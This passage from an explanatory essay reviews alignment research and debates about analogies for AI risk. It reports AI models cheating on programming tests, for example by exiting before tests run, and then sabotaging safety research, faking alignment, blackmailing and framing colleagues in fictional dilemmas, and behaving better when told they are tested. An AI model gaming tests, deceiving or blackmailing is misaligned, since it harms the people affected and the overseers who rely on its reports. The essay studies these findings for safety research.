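In those experiments the researchers trained the model directly on bad behaviour they had chosen. A developer is more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident, for instance through a flaw in a programming test. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model learned to cheat after they gave it information about exploiting such flaws and trained it on real programming environments from the company's own training. The model also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, although none of these other behaviours earned reward.

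According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked against this: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which here meant giving the model permission to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but mostly did not misbehave elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a set of ten measures, including blackmail and framing a colleague, while models trained on a version with correct tests did not. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as those that had never learned to cheat.

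Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, got less clear results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, but misalignment varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials, but its average misalignment rate over all the tests was 13 per cent. Permission to cheat did not clearly reduce misalignment, and models with permission did worst on two tests. This is weak evidence against the method, because the team trained only one small model for each wording, with a setting that they later found tends to reduce misalignment anyway.

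Other results also suggest that the effect depends on the details. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight, but did not produce broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no misaligned behaviour, though its models rarely cheated and so had little cheating to generalise from.

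The cases where permission worked are a problem for any attempt to predict goals from reward alone. Both groups of models learned to cheat for the same reward, but a single instruction changed how they behaved elsewhere. The behavioural selection model can accommodate this, because an obedient agent would also cheat once it had permission. Natural selection, breeding and cooling have no counterpart to this instruction, since there is no way to tell a fox, for example, that a test doesn't count. Human learning does have one, since boxers have permission to hit their opponents and don't usually conclude from years of boxing that it is fine to hit people in the street.

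Jose and Stastny tried giving the permission in advance, by teaching the model that cheating is harmless before any flawed training began. They used about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to have learned this, since it defended cheating in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

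The same method worked for creating a new association instead of overriding an old one. A model trained on documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences reasoned more about consequences after it learned to cheat. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

### Do reasons carry further than examples?

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas. In one, emails revealed to the model that the person about to shut it down was having an affair, and models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4, with tests for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

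| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

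The last row is the most striking, though the advice conversations were the best of many data sets that the team tried. In these conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has to act. Training on the advice conversations also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit, but training on test-like dilemmas did not. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas. It hardly ever chose blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

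In the final step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, so the subject of the conversations was not enough to produce the result. But the rewriting may have improved the judgment in the answers as well as the explanations, so the experiment doesn't establish that the explanations alone caused the improvement.

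Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so the model responded to dramatic stories by drawing on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut one blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

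OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt that failed. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. The first model did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations the first two models mostly scored alike, and in tasks where the models had to act, the three did not differ significantly.

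OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had made its choice, so including reasons can't account for the different outcomes. OpenAI gave its models no safety training afterwards and used a narrower range of scenarios. Either difference might explain the failure, but nobody has run the comparison needed to find out.

A supporter of the breeding comparison could have used the orange tiger reasoning to predict that training on test-like dilemmas would have narrow effects. But the comparison gives no reason to expect three million tokens of advice to work better, because breeders can't explain their reasons to their animals.

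### Predictions and results

The table gives each analogy the benefit of hindsight, since it is easier to see what an analogy implies once the result is known.

| What researchers did | Human evolution suggests | Breeding suggests | Energy minimisation suggests | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the coin after training | the agent pursues something that used to go with reward | the agent could do anything the training didn't test | the solution with more room wins, but nobody has measured which that is | agents ran to the end of the level |
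| Put the coin in random places in 2% of training levels | nothing | a better test produces better behaviour | the cost of ignoring the coin can outweigh simplicity | agents went for the coin far more often |
| Trained one goal, then another | old drives last | old traits last | order doesn't matter at equilibrium, but can matter if the system hasn't settled | early goals lasted and order mattered |
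| Trained a model on insecure code | nothing about unrelated subjects | other traits may change, but not which | the change may be sudden, but not what it will be | broad misbehaviour, sometimes only in certain settings |
| Gave permission to cheat | nothing | nothing | nothing | no spread to other misbehaviour in two studies, no clear benefit in a third |
| Trained on dilemmas like those in the tests | nothing | improvement in the tests only | nothing | improvement in the tests but not in a wider audit |
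| Trained on ethical advice with reasons | nothing | nothing | nothing | improvement in both |

The analogies work best for the small game-playing agents, which start with random parameters and learn only from reward. They explain least about language models that have already been trained on text about villains, rules and permission. This limits how useful the analogies are for current AI systems, because the two most promising interventions in the table, permission and reasons, both depend on what a model has learned from text.

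### From present models to more capable ones

These experiments are direct evidence about current AI because they are done on the same kind of network, and sometimes on the very models that companies have released. Unlike the analogies with evolution and energy minimisation, they don't require an argument that the system studied resembles a language model. But results differ between Claude, Llama and the smaller open models, so a finding about one model needs to be checked on others.

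Applying these results to far more capable systems is a much bigger step. A CoinRun agent can only run and jump, and a model in a fictional office can only send emails that reach no real person. Neither can gain anything by waiting for a better opportunity. A system that could really escape its developers' control would have options that no present model has had in training or in tests, and its motives might lead it to use them.

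More capable models may also be better at recognising a test. Golechha and colleagues added sentences to the prompts of a misaligned model. Telling it that it was being tested reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well. They tried this on only two models, and the differences were small. But if a future model can tell when it is being tested without being told, a low rate of blackmail in tests will be weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times.

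In the experiments at OpenAI, further reinforcement learning influenced realistic behaviour more than the documents about good and bad AIs did. If companies keep increasing the share of reinforcement learning in training, models' behaviour may depend less on characters learned from fiction and more on what earns reward. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work at larger scales, and they don't expect those methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

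Researchers can repeat the same experiments on each new generation of models and look for trends. If advice with reasons keeps working as models improve, that is some evidence that it will work on the next generation. The trend would be least reliable for the first model that can tell every test from real use, because no earlier model in the series would have had that ability.

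## When does an analogy count as evidence?

In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist offers human evolution as empirical evidence that AI will be hard to align. The optimist, who had expected evidence about AI, objects that this is the same old analogy to an unrelated field. That objection isn't decisive, because facts about one thing are sometimes good evidence about another. For example, pharmacologists learn a lot about human medicines by giving them to rats.

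### What makes a similarity relevant?

An argument from analogy uses a case we know well, the source, to draw a conclusion about one we know less well, the target. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that some have moons. He concluded that they might also have life.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for judging these arguments, and gives an example of a bad argument that counting would allow. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

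Extra similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so there might be life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore looked at connections within the source as well as similarities between source and target. In her 1966 account, the two must share observable features, those features must be causally related in the source to the feature being transferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that relation. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia article, sets two looser conditions. In the source, the shared features must be clearly connected to the transferred one, whether by cause, proof or strong correlation. There must also be reason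 to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference between the two.

### Evolution and energy under the test

Suppose someone wants to argue that AI systems, like humans, pursue something other than what the process that produced them selected for. To meet Bartha's first condition, they must explain what produced this result in humans. There are at least two explanations: selection acts only on a drive's effects, and no ancestor had the concept of genetic fitness.

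Evolution and training both act only on the effects of behaviour, so the analogy supports the claim that a model may learn to pursue a mere correlate of its reward. It doesn't support a claim about how far the model will depart from its developers' intentions. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, whereas a language model already has concepts such as honesty when post-training begins, and nobody knows how much of humans' departure from pursuing fitness came from lacking the concept.

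The comparison with energy minimisation starts from shared equations, so it is what Hesse calls a formal analogy. Such analogies can support strong predictions. For example, engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the same mathematics governs both. But a formal analogy can also fail. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by treating heat like a flowing fluid, and then discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable. Bartha replies that whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

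Bartha's version works better for SGD. The uneven noise in SGD is a critical difference if we want to infer a solution's probability from its loss, but it hardly affects the prediction that a lower learning rate reduces jitter. That prediction requires only a gradient that pulls the parameters back and random steps that shrink with the learning rate.

The comparison with a cooling metal fails the first condition when it is used to draw conclusions about an AI system's goals. The metal has no goals, so it has no connection between energy and goals that could carry over to the AI system.

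### Pope's rule and the exploding cars

Pope proposes that if we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sudden rise, and that mechanism is absent from AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration.

Pope explains the rule with a story about engineers who want to build reliable cars. None of their prototypes has ever caught fire, but someone warns that better ones will tend to explode, because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. exploded. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and have fitted its cars with armed landmines as hubcaps. Other makers can learn almost nothing from this. If they tried, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

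In Pope's analogy, the landmines represent the enormous amount that individuals learned in their lifetimes, which was lost at each death until culture began to preserve it. If that alone made a sudden rise almost certain, the rise is not evidence of a general tendency that AI would share.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this standard would rule out most reasoning from reference classes, the groups of similar past cases that forecasters use. Suppose ten earlier railways all went over budget, each for a known reason. One had a flooded tunnel and another had a strike. The new line has no tunnels and its workers are content, so a planner drops those two cases, then finds a reason to drop each of the others. No cases are left, but it would still be foolish to expect the new railway to come in on budget.

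The reply shows that the rule is dangerous when applied to a long series of cases, because the series can reveal a shared cause that no single case does. Here, that cause might be that planners don't allow for surprises. Human evolution is only one case, so it can't reveal such a pattern. Pope also answers that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. The dust on a pillow, for instance, isn't evidence about North Korea's nuclear weapons.

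Applying the rule also takes more knowledge than people usually have. An invented example shows what happens when we know a mechanism only in part. Suppose we start with a 20 per cent probability that learning systems have a general tendency to improve suddenly, which would make the human rise certain. Without that tendency, the rise was certain if Pope's mechanism was at work and had a 5 per cent chance if it wasn't.

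| Probability that Pope's mechanism was at work | Probability of a general tendency, given the human rise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

If people partly understand the mechanism behind an event, an analogy to that event is still some evidence, but much weaker than it would seem to someone who had never thought of the mechanism. Mowshowitz later accepted that if the human rise was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable instead of citing the rise. People still disagree about whether Pope has found the right mechanism, and whether AI that improves AI would bring back something like it.

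Mowshowitz also replied to the story itself, arguing that if a company with landmines for hubcaps had dominated the car market until recently, that would be worth knowing when deciding how far to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. The point is fair if the same customers and inspectors deal with every maker, since their failure to notice landmines would matter for all cars. We therefore have to apply the rule to each conclusion separately, because an event that is useless as evidence for one conclusion can be good evidence for another.

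### Does direct evidence replace the analogy?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay from January 2026, argues that the comparison with evolution is out of date. Broad analogies may have been a sensible part of a guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained models generalise. The essay compares this to estimating casualties in a war. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for predicting the next war. Using that to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine would be absurd, because even poor direct evidence about that war is much better.

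The essay also describes how an analogy with animals misled its author. In 2015 the author expected any AI with remotely intelligent behaviour to have easily observable goals, because intelligence and goals seem to go together in animals. Language models then learned to hold intelligent conversations with little sign of goals.

The main reply is that nobody has direct evidence about systems much more capable than today's. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, so engineers can test their ideas safely, and "after", when those ideas have to work the first time. S.K. adds in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no known model could live independently of people or take over the world, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could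 succeed.

This reply limits what experiments can establish, but it doesn't make evolution a better guide. Early humans weren't neural networks on the far side of the gap either, so both kinds of evidence require extrapolation. The war example suggests a way to combine them. Someone predicting a war's final toll after one month should start with the casualties so far and use earlier wars to judge how fighting tends to spread. A comparison with humans could likewise help with a question that experiments on present models can't answer, such as how drives change when an agent gains many new options, though the comparison would still have to pass Bartha's test on that question.

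### The charge of untestability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), writing for the AI company Mechanize in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more serious complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but say that a theory about how training works should also make predictions about existing models. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, nobody can test it in time.

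Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training didn't include, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these models to seem friendly, so friendly behaviour is weak evidence of their motives. Barnett and colleagues object that one could make the same argument about anybody. Someone who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

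We trust the colleague partly because we have known many people and hardly any were poisoners. We have no similar record of AI systems that could have seized power and chose not to. So the example shows that suspicion needs a reason, but it doesn't show that friendly behaviour is as reassuring from an AI as from a person.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite behaviour in present models, including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery, as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, so it fits a theory of human drives better. S.K. points instead to models' fascination with spirals, which is hard to explain as a human trait. This exchange counts against calling the alien-drives theory completely untestable, because evidence can favour one theory over the other only if they predict different things. But nobody said beforehand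 which behaviours would count as alien.

Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Supporters compare this to forecasting the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. That is possible in principle, but scientists can check climate models against past climates, and there has been no superintelligence to check predictions about AI against. Optimists have the same problem, because if a hopeful theory and a gloomy one make the same predictions about every model so far, those models can't show which is right. To get better evidence, both sides would have to predict how some measurable behaviour will change as models become more capable.

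Critics of the evolution analogy also use analogies. Barnett and colleagues prefer the comparison with human learning, and argue that a person raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it. S.K. answers that many people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have it anyway. Teaching people to approve of a rule is easier than getting them to follow it when tempted, and developers need something closer to the second from a powerful AI.

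### Four uses of an analogy

Much of the disagreement about the evolution analogy arises because people use it for different purposes. One purpose is to explain an idea that has other support. For example, human evolution is a quick way to explain that selecting for an effect needn't produce something that wants the effect. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that an analogy too weak to prove the conclusion gives the listener only an illusion of understanding. It compares AI to the motion of rockets in space, which it says students have to learn without help from anything in daily life. This standard is too strict, because a teacher can explain an orbit by describing a ball thrown so fast that it keeps missing the ground, as long as the teacher also says where the comparison stops holding.

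People also use analogies to find hypotheses. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes showing that an idea deserves investigation, as Franklin did, from showing that it is probable. The standard for deserving investigation is low, but a bad analogy can still waste years. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for patterns like musical harmonics. Quantum mechanics later explained that light quite differently.

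By this measure the brain analogy has done better than the evolution analogy. One critic of the evolution analogy points out that neuroscience helped to inspire convolutional networks and experience replay (training again on stored experiences). The critic knows of no similar advance in deep learning that came from evolution. A defender lists many parallels, for example that species lose organs they no longer use, just as networks lose skills they no longer practise. The critic replies that parallels are easy to find once the results are known.

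One case is enough to show that something is possible, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts human evolution as such a case. But someone might still doubt that a neural network can go wrong in the same way. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are better evidence on that point.

Estimating how likely something is takes much more evidence. If humans are the only case, the evidence favours a theory that selection goes wrong 90 per cent of the time by only three to one over a theory that it goes wrong 30 per cent of the time. Counting the millions of other animal species would add little. None of them pursues genetic fitness as such, but they all lack the concept of fitness, so for this purpose they are close to a single case.
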